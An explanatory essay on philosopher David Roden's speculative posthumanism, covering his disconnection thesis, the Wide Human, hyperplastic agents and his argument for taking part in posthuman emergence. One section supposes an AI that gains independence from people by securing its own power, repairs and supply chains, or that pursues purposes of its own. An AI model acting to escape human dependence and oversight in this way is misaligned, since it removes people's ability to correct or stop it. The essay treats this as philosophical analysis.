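# David Roden on the ethics of becoming posthuman

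## What Roden means by a posthuman

David Roden is a British philosopher who taught at the Open University for two decades, until 2022. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate on deconstruction, Jacques Derrida's method of reading philosophy. In his book *Posthuman Life* (2014), and in articles before and after it, he argues that technology might produce agents so unlike present humans that nobody could judge their lives beforehand, and that anyone who wants to judge those lives has a reason to take part in the agents' emergence.

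Roden defined a posthuman by what it has broken away from and left almost everything about its character open, because he wanted a definition that didn't assume posthumans would resemble us. Most writing on the subject, by contrast, takes a posthuman to be a person with improvements, such as a longer life or a better memory. The debate, in the words of Routledge's summary of *Posthuman Life*, "projects a human face onto an empty screen". Enthusiasts and critics disagree about whether the improvements would be worth having, but both picture an upgraded or a spoiled version of us.

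### Speculative posthumanism and its neighbours

Roden's starting point is what he calls speculative posthumanism, which he stated in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010) as the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He claims that this is metaphysically and technically possible, not that it will happen or that it would be for the better.

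Roden's claim is also weaker than the best-known prediction in the area. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012), he compared it with the computer scientist Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that minds able to design more intelligent minds would set off a runaway series of improvements. Roden's claim doesn't depend on such a runaway. He argues that natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and that there seems to be no reason why new forms should stop appearing now. This gives little support to the idea that posthumans could arise through technology in particular, but his claim is modest enough to need little support.

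Readers often confuse speculative posthumanism with transhumanism, and Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calls this an "egregious mistake". Transhumanism is an ethical programme, which holds that people ought to use technology to enhance human capacities such as intelligence or empathy. John Danaher, explaining the book's terms for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), borrows a summary of its aims from the transhumanist David Pearce: super-longevity, super-intelligence and super well-being. Roden (2014), in a set of short definitions, describes transhumanist values as "largely humanist", since transhumanists want to cultivate what education and politics were already supposed to cultivate, only with some added tools. A person can accept speculative posthumanism and reject transhumanism. Roden's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page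 gives the example of people who want humanity to relinquish certain technologies, who may oppose posthuman life because they think it is a serious possibility.

The same caution explains why Roden writes of "alteration" and avoids "enhancement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. In the 2012 essay, Roden objects that some ways of becoming posthuman might not improve anything. He imagines people who come to think together in a rich, non-linguistic medium. They gradually lose language, and with it the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. They have lost a central human capacity and gained one that has no name yet, so it is hard to say that they have been enhanced. He also uses an example from popular culture,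 the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective that has formidable technical powers but suppresses its members' individual reflection.

Critical posthumanism, the other neighbouring position, is a school in the humanities whose well-known figures include Katherine Hayles, Donna Haraway and Cary Wolfe. It criticises the picture of the human subject as a self-contained, rational, self-governing individual, and the central place of that picture in philosophy. Critical posthumanists argue that much human thinking already depends on tools, symbols and other bodies. Herbrechter (2026), a member of the school, writes in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that critical posthumanists tend to stress the "entanglement" of humans and nonhumans.

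This school poses a difficulty for Roden. If humans have always been part machine, then brain implants and smart devices are more of the same, and there is no posthuman stage to speculate about. The philosopher Andy Clark drew that conclusion in 2003. In his 2010 article, Roden accepts the premise but disputes the conclusion. If humans have no fixed nature, and the mental powers they now share came from a long history with tools and languages, then more of that history could undo those powers. The premise does rule out using the nature of the human mind to work out in advance what posthumans would be like. Roden's reply succeeds against the claim that a break between humans and posthumans cannot happen, but it doesn't address Clark's milder claim that the next few steps will probably feel like the last few.

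### The Wide Human and its descendants

Roden kept the idea that people and their tools form a single system, which he called the Wide Human. It consists of biological humans together with their technologies, institutions, languages and domestic animals. He distinguished it from the narrow human, which is the biological species *Homo sapiens*.

The case for treating this as one thing is that people and what they have made depend on each other. Cities and financial markets would stop without people to run them, but people have also been shaped by what they have made. Roden cites research on dairy farming, which began around 10,000 BC and favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so the first herders unknowingly changed their descendants' bodies. Arithmetic is a more everyday example. People's inborn number sense can't handle arbitrarily large numbers, so they rely on written numerals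 and routines such as long division, which each generation learns from the last.

Something is wide human for as long as it depends on the system for its continued functioning and contributes to the system's operation. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and domesticated animals all qualify, and in the 2018 article Roden adds the reader's pet pig. The toothbrush example shows that being wide human requires neither a mind nor human DNA. A person is human in both senses.

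Posthumans, if there are ever any, will come from somewhere in this system, and Roden did not want to assume that they will come from its biological part. Hence the notion of wide descent. The 2012 definition is recursive, which means that it fixes a first generation and then gives a rule for reaching every later one. A wide human descendant is anything that results from a technically mediated process whose cause is either

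- a part of the Wide Human, whether that part is biological, technological or a mixture, or
- another wide human descendant.

A synthetic bacterium assembled in a laboratory is a wide descendant under the first clause. A second organism that results from the bacterium's own makeup and further engineering qualifies under the second clause, even if no person helped make it. Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used a looser definition that allowed any "replicative or productive process". An ordinary baby counts as a wide descendant under that wording, whereas the later definition requires technical mediation.

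Wide descent is cheap. A new toothbrush has it too. What makes a descendant posthuman is a further event.

### Disconnection

Roden calls that event disconnection. In the 2012 essay, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

The second clause covers later generations. A machine built by an already independent machine never belonged to the Wide Human, so it cannot have ceased to belong, and without the second clause it would not count as posthuman. Roden kept both clauses in his 2014 book, which Rick Searle quotes in *The King of Weird Futures* on Utopia or Dystopia. But the meaning of "disconnection thesis" changed. In the 2011 abstract, the term referred to the idea that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or measure their value. From 2012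 on, the thesis is about independence, and a disconnected being might be perfectly intelligible.

Roden asks whether a thing is still part of a particular large whole, as one might ask whether a province still belongs to an empire. The answer depends on the thing's relations, not its inner nature, and neither of the two clauses mentions a human essence. An essential property is one that no member of a kind can lack. If rationality were essential to humans, a being that lost it would no longer be human, and one could define posthumans by such losses. Roden also argues against essences, because good scientific explanations of how species and other structures arise seem not to use them, but his definition would still stand if that argument failed. By 2018 he was putting the point more bluntly: if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is, so it is best to do without one. Kasper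 Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found him convincing on this point and agreed that his critics had wrongly assumed that only essential differences between biological categories could be significant.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar had already proposed a similar definition based on reproduction, in which posthumans would appear when radical enhancement left two populations unable to interbreed. Roden thought this was too closely tied to ordinary biology. Laboratories can move genes across species barriers, and the test does not apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually.

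A drawback of defining posthumans by what they leave is that the definition gives no information about what they become. Wennemann (2016), in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, quotes an interview in which Roden conceded that his characterisation is "human-relative".

### Why a discarded phone does not count

Taken literally, the first clause would count some discarded objects as posthuman. A phone left in a drawer no longer serves any human use, and it doesn't need people to stay there. Roden excludes such cases in 2018 by stipulating that only agents can disconnect. Hulks, ruins and old phones are not posthuman, because they do nothing for themselves once people have finished with them.

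Roden's account of the posthuman therefore depends on what counts as an agent, and he requires little of one. An agent is a system that maintains itself and has some degree of what he calls functional autonomy, the capacity to use the world to survive while becoming useful to other things in turn. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, while getting fitter or learning a skill increases it. An agent doesn't need language or personhood, which sets Roden against philosophers such as Daryl Wennemann, for whom a true agent must be able to answer for its actions with reasons. Raus thought the book should have said more about the gap between this minimal agency and moral agency. The complaint is fair, because a being could be very good at keeping itself going and have no notion of obligation.

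If the pet pig escaped and lived wild in a forest, it would have left the Wide Human, and it would plainly be an agent. Roden calls posthumans "feral" technological entities, but the feral pig would still not be posthuman, because no technical alteration of its powers made it independent.

### Degrees and routes

Roden compares disconnection to a new species splitting off from an old one, and in the 2012 essay he allows that it might be slow relative to individual lives, or might stay incomplete. The people who gave up language for some other medium could keep a vestigial ability to talk to everyone else. In 2010 he had said of a similar case that whether such people were posthuman or merely transhuman would depend on what kinds of interaction outsiders could still have with them.

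Roden also does not tie the posthuman to any particular technology. Artificial intelligences, uploaded minds, cyborgs and synthetic organisms might all become posthuman, and they would have little else in common. A being with less than human abilities is unlikely to qualify, since it would have trouble surviving alone, but Roden does not exclude it.

Searle objects that Roden looks for strangeness in the wrong place. Isolation produced new species on the Galápagos, he says, but technology now develops everywhere at once, and something truly disruptive is more likely to arise inside the Wide Human, where the resources are, than in a separate enclave. He may well be right, but Roden's definition would survive, because it depends on independence rather than strangeness. A bizarre machine that needs human technicians is wide human, while a self-sufficient colony of robots on an asteroid is posthuman,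 even if their minds are thoroughly familiar. However, Roden's ethical problem, the posthuman impasse, arises from lives too alien to evaluate. Independence alone does not make a life alien, so he has to argue separately that posthuman lives would be.

### An artificial intelligence as an example

An AI that runs in a data centre is a wide descendant, because engineers, older software and manufactured chips together produced it. But it also needs electricity and repairs and does work for people, so it is part of the Wide Human and not posthuman. Roden said in 2012 that the AI systems of the time were not posthuman either, because biological humans had to build and maintain them and they drew their power from other human artefacts.

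That remark was about the machines of 2012. It stops being true when some AI can secure its own power, repairs and replacements without people. Greater intelligence alone is not enough, because a system could outdo people at every intellectual task and still shut down when they cut its power.

If the AI designs a successor, the successor is a wide descendant under the second clause of that definition, but it is no more posthuman than its parent as long as it runs on the same grid. If changes to its design lead a later model to operate its own mines, solar panels and workshops, and it no longer relies on anything people do, that model has disconnected. Whatever it builds afterwards is posthuman from the start.

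Some intermediate cases are hard to classify, such as an AI that pursues purposes of its own, earns money, and pays human technicians to maintain its hardware. By the 2012 test, this AI is still part of the Wide Human because it depends on it and contributes to it. The 2018 article puts more weight on the ability to acquire purposes that humans did not set, and by that standard the AI seems to have at least begun to leave. Roden does not settle such cases, and by 2018 he held that his thesis supplies no criteria for determining when a disconnection has occurred.

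## Why human standards may not fit posthumans

Independence alone does not make a life alien, so Roden needs a further argument to show that the standards people would apply to posthuman lives might not fit them. He challenges four of these standards: enhancement, human essence, personhood and species membership.

### Enhancement

By the transhumanist standard, a posthuman life is better than ours if it has more of what we already value, such as health or intelligence. Bostrom defines posthumans by their greatly increased capacities, which fits this standard. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has a more careful version, which Roden discusses in his 2012 essay. Buchanan holds that enhancing a capacity only means making it work more effectively, which doesn't imply that its owner is better off. A sharper memory, for example, might make someone miserable.

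Roden thinks even this assumes too much, because it supposes that the capacities stay the same and only their level changes. His example of thinkers who give up language is meant to show how the capacities themselves could change. He draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that nobody can have beliefs without grasping what a belief is. On his view, a believer has to understand that she could be mistaken, which requires seeing that other people may hold true or false beliefs about the same thing. Davidson thought this depended on a shared language. If he was right, a community that gradually lost its language might eventually lose belief as well. Even if its members gained other capacities in exchange, the change would not be a matter of having more or less of the same ones.

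The Borg are a weaker example than they look, because Bostrom asks for only one greatly increased capacity, and so the collective seems to satisfy his definition even though its individual drones do not. But the example shows that a being can satisfy the definition without being any sort of improvement. Danaher made a similar point for the IEET, writing that a hive-mind society could negate much of what people value in present societies.

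Roden's objection applies only to mixed cases. If our descendants kept all our capacities and lived to 300 in good health, his objection wouldn't stop us from calling that an improvement. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, attacks the more general claim that posthumanity would be a greater good. Vaccari argues that this claim needs a universal basis for valuing things and that the attempt to supply one fails, which leaves posthumanity a concept "with no moral force". Roden has similar doubts about ranking posthuman lives but draws a different conclusion, since people might help create posthumans whether or not they can rank them.

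### Human essence

If humans have an essence, posthumans look easier to evaluate. We can list the traits no human can lack, work out which of them a given posthuman would be missing, and ask how bad each loss is. Roden calls this the "apophatic method", after the theologians who held that we can describe God only by saying what He is not. For example, if humans are necessarily moral persons, able to deliberate and govern themselves, then a human who stopped being a moral person would become posthuman. If persons are also the sources of moral value, as the political philosopher John Rawls held, that change is plainly a loss.

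Roden replies with his general argument that science doesn't need essences. Natural selection produces new species by amplifying some differences between individual organisms and suppressing others, not by imposing a form on passive material. Roden also borrows the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's idea of a "flat ontology", in which the world contains only individuals, some as small as a cell and some as large as a species, and nothing above them determines what each must be. Natural things have no priority over artificial ones in such a world, so originating in a laboratory doesn't count against a posthuman.

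Roden's reply rules out the appeal to a human essence but doesn't answer the worry behind it. The verdict in the Rawlsian example rests on the premise that persons are the sources of moral value, and that premise doesn't require an essence. Losing one's eyesight is usually bad even though eyesight isn't essential to being human. A critic can likewise reject essentialism and still say that a being unable to deliberate lacks something of great value, whatever its ancestors were.

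### Personhood and minds without a self

That critic relies on a standard of personhood. Liberals such as Rawls value the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. For Wennemann, a true agent answers to reasons and can see himself as a member of a community. Roden observed in 2018 that this implies posthuman agents will be social beings like us, and arguably language users, however strange their bodies. Our ethical vocabulary would then apply to them.

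Roden counters with the possibility of a mind that has experiences but no self. Vinge had speculated that rich connections between posthuman brains might be incompatible with the sense of being one persisting subject. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers a possible reason, arguing that our sense of being someone, here and now, depends on having senses and limbs that belong to a single organism. A swarm intelligence spread over many mobile processors would have no such body, and its experience might be impersonal in a way we can't imagine. Roden thinks it might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse for it. He had already concluded in his 2010 article that ideas such as autonomy and responsibility would not apply to a mind of this kind.

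Followers of Immanuel Kant may object that experience requires a subject, since for Kant the subject binds sensations into experience of a common world. Roden points out that Kant himself allowed for an intellect that knows things directly and has no sensations to bind. This makes a mind without a self a coherent idea, though it doesn't show that anyone could build one.

The example is also a bigger problem for some ethical theories than for others. A theory that values self-government doesn't apply to a being with no self to govern. But the argument doesn't show that such a mind couldn't feel pain, and pain might be bad even if it didn't belong to a self.

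### An agent that can rewrite itself

Roden's more radical example is the "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its own structure and remain an agent with that ability. He set out the argument in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), inspired by Steve Omohundro's speculations about the goals of intelligent robots. Suppose the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy to break the association, but a hyperplastic agent would find the relevant circuits and disconnect them.

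The argument depends on anomalous monism, Davidson's view of mind and body. On this view, every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect the mental description with the physical one. Davidson argued that we decide what someone believes by making the best overall sense of what she says and does, and that further evidence about the rest of her outlook can always lead us to revise. Physical descriptions don't work like this, so even a complete physical account of her brain would give no reliable way to deduce what she believes.

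From there Roden reasons as follows.

1. The agent has an agenda. It doesn't tinker at random, but wants changes that keep it alive, preserve its power to change itself and achieve whatever else it is after.
2. It makes the changes physically, by altering whatever serves it as a brain.
3. If its agenda is about beliefs and desires, it needs to know which beliefs and desires a physical change will produce. Without laws connecting the two, it can't work this out.
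4. Rules of thumb won't help. They work for people because human brains keep roughly the same design. The agent's design may change completely, so a rule that held in one phase of its existence may fail in the next.
5. The agent can't even count on keeping the beliefs it has. A person can assume that she will go on believing something until she meets evidence against it, but the agent's next alteration might delete the belief whatever the evidence.

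Roden concludes that the agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire in predicting itself or others of its kind. If it plans, it must plan in other terms. It would not be a person by Wennemann's standard, because it could not answer to a community's norms.

Some philosophers would deny that a hyperplastic being is an agent, because they think agency consists in taking part in shared practices, especially linguistic ones. Roden replies that they still have to say what makes behaviour part of a practice. He thinks the most plausible answer is that a competent interpreter would judge it to be so. But the interpreter is also an agent, and the theory hasn't explained her agency. This shows that the theory is incomplete, but it doesn't show that hyperplastic agents are possible.

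In 2015 Roden said he was assuming that Davidson was right. In 2018 he called the assumption "modest", and described it as the view that mental life depends on the body's physical state but can't be reduced to it or inferred from it. Many philosophers would not find that modest. Roden acknowledges that reductionists such as John Bickle have ways to connect psychology with physical science without the laws that Davidson rules out. If one of these let the agent calculate how each alteration would affect its beliefs, the third step would fail. The fourth step is also doubtful, because an agent that could rewrite any part of itself might choose to leave most of itself alone, and ordinary rules of thumb would then serve it about as well as they serve us.

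Roden later described hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that worlds like ours may not permit, and the example as "salutary not demonstrative". The example still works as a warning, because we know of no guarantee that every capable agent will think in terms of reasons.

### Species membership

Agar, who defined posthumans by their inability to interbreed with humans, also opposes radical enhancement because he thinks the integrity of the human species matters morally. The bioethicist George Annas and his colleagues similarly tie human rights to membership of the species. Roden calls Agar's approach "misguided ethical naturalism" because it gives natural boundaries a priority over artificial ones that a flat ontology doesn't support. Buchanan grants that differently altered groups might treat each other badly but denies that a species boundary would change what they owed each other. These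 are good objections to a biological test, since members of two populations could remain friends, colleagues and fellow citizens even if the populations lost the ability to interbreed.

In *Empathy and Alteration*, Meacham (2014) accepts that biological species can't serve as the ethical standard and proposes another, based on whether we experience some beings as our own kind. His method is phenomenology, the tradition begun by Edmund Husserl, which describes the structure of lived experience. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who observed that stepping aside for a passer-by is different from stepping aside to avoid a billboard. We perceive the other body, before any reasoning, as experiencing the world much as we do. Husserl called this empathy, by which he didn't mean catching someone's emotions. For Meacham, beings belong to the same phenomenological species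 when the empathy between them is rich enough for them to share a world, where they can dispute what is true and pursue common projects.

Androids and extraterrestrials could meet this standard, and infants do, because adults can read their bodies from the start. But Meacham also thinks that ethical solidarity rests on the suffering and vulnerability that bodies express, and that we respond most strongly to those whose experience is most like our own. If some people's descendants could no longer feel certain kinds of pain, they would find it harder to empathise with those who still could. He expects the bonds between groups to weaken rather than suddenly break, and he urges caution about alterations that might have this effect.

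Roden's objections to Agar don't apply to this position, because how a being reproduces has no bearing on whether it can share a world with us. His doubts about phenomenology are more relevant. In the 2018 article he argues that some features of experience are "dark", meaning that having them gives us little understanding of them. For instance, time seems to flow continuously, but nobody can attend to it finely enough to tell whether it does. If introspection can't reveal the structure of our own experience, it can't establish what every possible mind must be like. Meacham can largely accept this, since his argument is mainly about whom humans respond to.

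Meacham has identified a problem that Roden's examples of alien lives do not remove. Even if posthumans flourished, the people living alongside them might lose some of the fellow feeling on which public health care and poverty relief partly rest. However, the standard doesn't tell us whether a posthuman's own life is worth living. A swarm mind might matter even if we felt nothing for it. Meacham himself remarks that most Europeans have met the drowning of migrants in the Mediterranean with "a collective shrug". If people can feel so little for members of their own species, the strength of their feelings is a poor guide to what they owe anyone else.

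### Hard to interpret, but not closed to us

In 2010 Roden came close to saying that humans could never understand posthumans. He compared them to Kant's thing-in-itself, which humans can never know. But in the same article he raised the objection that a fixed limit on human thought presupposes a fixed human nature, an idea he rejects. By 2012 he had adopted this objection as his own position. If humans could never understand some being, whatever happened to them, that inability would have to be part of the human essence. Without essences, humans have no such permanent inability. Posthumans may be very hard to interpret, but nobody has grounds for holding that they are uninterpretable in principle.

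He also suggests that the technology that produced posthumans might produce go-betweens to help humans understand them, such as people able to think both in sentences and in whatever medium posthumans used instead. "Posthuman Studies" could then become a workable field of research. Vinge had imagined something similar in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where "applied theologians" study godlike posthumans from observatories at the edge of the galaxy.

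In 2011 Roden considered a more sweeping objection, drawn from Davidson, that the idea of a radically alien way of thinking makes no sense. On Davidson's view, we can treat something as having thoughts only if we can find it largely rational and largely right about the world. If nobody could ever translate a supposed system of concepts, we would have no reason to call it one. Roden answered that this shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not that we could interpret them. The answer is fair, but it makes the barrier to understanding posthumans a practical one, which still causes an ethical problem because people have to make decisions with the abilities they have.

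The 2015 argument is harder to reconcile with the limit Roden had set himself. In it, he concludes that hyperplastic agents would be "radically uninterpretable", because interpreters in Davidson's sense begin by assuming that others' beliefs are mostly sensible. But he claims only that we could not understand such agents without abandoning the concepts we now use to understand ourselves. Someone who abandoned those concepts might understand the agents, but it is doubtful that she would still be judging by human standards.

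### Moral agents and the lessons of suffering

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Raus extends his complaint about the gap between agency and moral agency to the places where *Posthuman Life* does discuss morality. There, he writes, the book relies on a post-Kantian picture of beings who reflect on which principles to act on. Posthumans might reflect better than we do, and on that picture they would be more moral. Raus objects that this leaves out moral motivation and emotion. Posthumans who deliberated brilliantly but cared about nobody would not be morally better than we are.

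Roden's book offers a partial reply. He writes that what looks to us like a moral danger could be "an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being". But this concerns the value of posthuman lives, and Raus also asks how posthumans would behave. A posthuman's life could matter even if the posthuman recognised no duties to anyone, just as infants' lives matter although infants are not moral agents.

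Nemura (根村, 2023), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, offers Roden some help by drawing on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that humans devised morality to escape the dangerous conflicts their limited sympathies would otherwise cause. Nemura takes this to mean that the will to keep oneself going, which Roden's minimal agents also have in some form, can be a starting point for ethics. That may be true among posthumans, but humans had this motive for morality because they threatened one another and had to live together. A posthuman that no longer depended on humans might have no such motive towards them.

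Searle raises a different objection. He reads Roden as arguing that, because there is no human essence, we should be free to create whatever posthumans we want. He compares this to a parent refusing to use the hard lessons of his youth in raising his own children. Searle argues that humanity has made great moral progress and should apply what it has learned, above all about suffering, so that any posthumans we create suffer less than we do.

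Roden doesn't draw the inference that Searle attributes to him. In 2012 he accepted that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, and that people have a duty to try to avoid bad outcomes. But Searle's positive proposal is harder to dismiss than any of the four standards Roden attacks, because it requires only a being that can suffer, not personhood or a shared species. Roden's examples mostly leave open the possibility of suffering. People who had lost language could still be in pain, and perhaps a swarm could too.

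"Less than we do" is hard to apply because it requires a comparison between minds. If a mind has no self, it isn't clear what we would be comparing, or which signs of suffering we should look for. A hyperplastic agent might delete its pain, or turn it into a state that nobody has a word for. So we can't use suffering to rank every posthuman life, though we can use it to rule some out. If designers had good evidence that a being they planned to make would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to make it, however alien it was in other respects.

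## The argument for taking part

Designers will seldom have evidence that clear. Roden's ethical problem concerns the more ordinary case, in which people may be helping to produce posthumans but can't tell whether the results would be good or bad.

### The posthuman impasse

In his 2012 essay, Roden describes two policies toward posthumans. Accounting means assessing the ethics of helping to create them. Discounting means considering only what a technology will do to humans and their modestly enhanced descendants. He holds that people have a prima facie duty to account, one that stands unless something weightier overrides it, because posthumans would result from human actions and the stakes would be very high. But people can't account for lives they are unable to evaluate, and discounting, though possible, is irresponsible. Roden calls this the posthuman impasse.

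He illustrates it with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 matches supply and demand too fast for any being with a personal consciousness to keep up. Software agents take over, and inhabited planets are ground up for more "productive" uses. Stross's writing tells readers that this is dreadful, but people facing a real successor to their own economy would have no author to tell them. Roden adds that we can't assume a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than a world with humans and no posthumans. He may be right if we compare only the finished worlds, but his claim is much less plausible for the transition from the human world to the posthuman one, in which billions of people might die.

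In 2010 Roden applied the impasse only to transhumanists, who recommend interventions that might produce posthumans. In 2012 he extended it to anyone whose technical activity might help produce them, which includes nearly everyone in an industrial society.

### Why evaluation has to wait

Roden responds that people can evaluate posthumans, but not in advance. He borrows the idea of diachronic emergence from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it arises from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the starting state without letting the process run. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple, fixed rules, but the only way to learn what many starting patterns will turn into is to run them.

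Roden has two reasons for expecting disconnection to be like this. The first, in the 2012 essay, is about feasibility. Controlled nuclear fusion may be consistent with physics, but only a working model would prove for sure that it can be done. Similarly, nobody can be sure that a technology could lead to a disconnection until someone has built it, and by then a disconnection may be under way. The second reason is in the 2011 abstract, where he argues that any simulation able to predict disconnections would be powerful enough to set off a singularity itself.

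These reasons give Roden good grounds for saying that forecasts about posthumans will be poor and incomplete, but he argues as if they were worthless. We could know something about the beings that would result from a disconnection without knowing which technologies could lead to one. Even in the Game of Life, some patterns are easy to predict. Engineers who can't predict everything a system will do may still know what they built it to pursue, or whether it has anything that works like pain.

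### The argument and its versions

Put together, the 2012 argument runs as follows.

1. Our technical activity may produce posthumans.
2. We have a prima facie duty to evaluate what we help to produce.
3. Disconnection is diachronically emergent, so nobody can know its moral character beforehand.
4. People may be able to evaluate it during or after the event.
5. So anyone with an interest in evaluating posthumans has an interest in bringing them about, or in becoming one.

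Roden concludes that there is an interest in taking part, which is weaker than a duty. He also limits the case for becoming posthuman to circumstances where it would make posthumans easier to interpret, and he admits that some ethicists may prefer to go on discounting.

Roden was bolder in his 2011 abstract, which ends by claiming that speculative posthumanism implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". There he prefers becoming posthuman to merely witnessing it, because those who change might be able to shape posthuman life for themselves. But if posthuman life is as unpredictable as Roden thinks, it is hard to see how the first people to enter it could shape it. He also says that anything short of a commitment to engineering posthumans is an uninformed rejection of their value, though someone who declines to build something she knows nothing about may have suspended judgment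 about its value. Neither claim appears in the 2012 essay.

The 2010 version is the least demanding, and its reasoning is also different. Roden wrote that we can judge the posthuman only if we are already becoming "just a little posthuman". Following Derrida, he argued that applying a principle to a new case partly reinvents the principle, so a transformation might alter the standards by which people had hoped to judge it. Taking part could mean developing and testing enhancement technologies, making cybernetic art, or exploring possibilities in philosophy and literature, so a novelist would count as well as a volunteer who tries out a brain implant.

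Roden's later texts undermine this broad notion of taking part. In 2012 he held that speculating about technologies nobody has built gives no substantive information about posthuman lives, although it can be a healthy exercise in imagining how different they might be. In 2018 he wrote that substantive knowledge could come only from making posthumans or becoming posthuman. A novel can't supply that knowledge. Testing an enhancement reveals more, but it mainly shows what the enhancement does to someone who still belongs to the Wide Human. The safer ways of taking part therefore tend to reveal the least about posthuman lives.

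### Does a duty to evaluate give a reason to create?

People could also avoid producing posthumans, and then there would be nothing to evaluate. A company has a duty to monitor the side effects of its drugs, but that duty gives it no reason to launch one. The duty Roden describes seems to be conditional in the same way, since he bases it on the fact that posthumans would come from our own actions.

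He could answer that nobody knows how to abstain. If people can't tell which lines of research lead to a disconnection, they can't tell whether they have stopped contributing to one. Others may also carry on regardless. This gives people a good reason to stay close to an emergence that is already happening, and perhaps to join it, but not to start one.

The duty also comes from human ethics. Roden can consistently accept this while doubting that human ethics fits posthumans, since rules against cruelty bind people in their treatment of animals that have no idea of a rule. The duty's purpose is harder to explain. In the 2012 essay, the purpose is to improve the chances of good posthuman outcomes, or at least to avoid bad ones, and "good" has to mean good by some standard. Roden has already argued that our own standard may not apply, but if the standard is one that will arise along with the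 posthumans, people are being asked to serve a standard that nobody has seen.

### What a trial would be worth

People have to weigh even a strong interest in knowing against the danger of finding out. An invented example, not Roden's, shows how much it matters whether people can turn back. Suppose a disconnection has an even chance of being good, worth 100, or bad, worth −200. People can commit to it blindly, abstain, or run a trial that reveals which it is but subtracts 5 from the result.

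| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit blindly | ½ × 100 + ½ × (−200) | −50 |
| Abstain | nothing changes | 0 |
| Reversible trial | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 | 45 |
| Irreversible trial | ½ × 100 + ½ × (−200) − 5 | −55 |

The reversible trial is the best policy because people go ahead only if the news is good, and the irreversible trial is the worst because people accept the trial's drawbacks for information they can no longer use. If people can undo what they have done with probability *r* after bad news, the trial is worth 100*r* − 55, so it beats abstaining only if *r* is above 0.55.

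Disconnection is unlikely to have a high *r*. A disconnected being no longer depends on us, so we couldn't end the trial by cutting its power or withdrawing the technicians. We could stop before it became independent, but by Roden's account we would not yet have seen what we wanted to evaluate. Stopping might also mean killing a being whose life was worth living, a harm that the table leaves out.

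Roden could reject the whole calculation. He denies that we can assume a common scale for human and posthuman lives, and without one the figures 100 and −200 mean nothing. But if no scale covers both kinds of life, there still won't be one after a disconnection, and it becomes unclear what the evaluation he recommends would consist of. A participant might understand a posthuman life in great detail and still be unable to say whether creating it had been a good idea.

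### What the first disconnection could teach

Some of the risk might be worth taking if one disconnection taught people about the rest. Humphreys holds that diachronic emergence surprises us only once, because after people have seen a certain kind of process produce a certain kind of property, they can predict that it will do so again. Roden relies on this point, but it is of limited use to him because his definition of disconnection covers such different technologies. People who watched a swarm of robots break away would learn something about robot swarms but very little about uploaded minds. They might have to run the risk again for each new kind of technology.

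Another question is who does the judging. The American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a general form of this question in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences change what we care about, and we can't know what they are like until we have them. In her best-known example, you can become a vampire, and friends who have already done it all say they love it. Their testimony doesn't settle the matter, because they now have a vampire's tastes. Paul suggests that in such cases we can choose based on whether we want to discover what the new life is like. This resembles Roden's interest in finding out, but it fits a choice about one's own life better than a choice whose results others must live with.

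Someone who has been altered might approve of the change because it made her approve, while someone unaltered keeps the old standards but may not understand what she is seeing. Roden's best resource for dealing with this is a go-between who can think in both human and posthuman ways. She could report on the new life while still understanding what other people wanted to know, and they could compare reports from several go-betweens. This would work for gradual changes, but it wouldn't help if there were no halfway state, or if learning the new way of thinking slowly changed the go-between's values too. In 2018 Roden acknowledged a related problem, writing that we can't deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation".

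### The argument from flexibility

The last chapter of *Posthuman Life* contains another argument for experiment, which doesn't depend on any duty to evaluate. Nemura describes it in detail. Roden calls the position vital posthumanism and builds it on functional autonomy, the capacity for self-maintenance that he requires of any agent. On his account, whatever a self-maintaining system needs to function is a value for it, so sunlight is a value for a plant, although the plant doesn't want anything.

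Roden then argues that agents today live inside technical systems that nobody controls. Their surroundings may change unpredictably, and what keeps them going now may stop working. An agent that can form new connections with the world has a better chance of surviving such changes than one that depends on a single way of living. Agents therefore have an interest in being as flexible as they can, and in experimenting with new bodies and ways of functioning to find out which of them preserve their autonomy. Roden says the value of this flexibility is local rather than intrinsic, because it depends on technology being out of control. In a stable world, or one where people could steer their technology, agents would no longer have this reason to experiment.

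Nemura reads Roden here as describing how agents maintain themselves in present conditions and leaving it to us whether to adopt that as an ethic. Roden later said much the same in an interview with Bogna Konior (2020), *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*, where he called wider functional autonomy "an existential necessity" but said that maximising it "isn't a moral prescription". The argument is perhaps best taken as conditional advice that if you want to keep going in an unpredictable world, you should stay flexible. It gives no reason to think that someone who would rather live as she does now, and accept the risk, is making a mistake.

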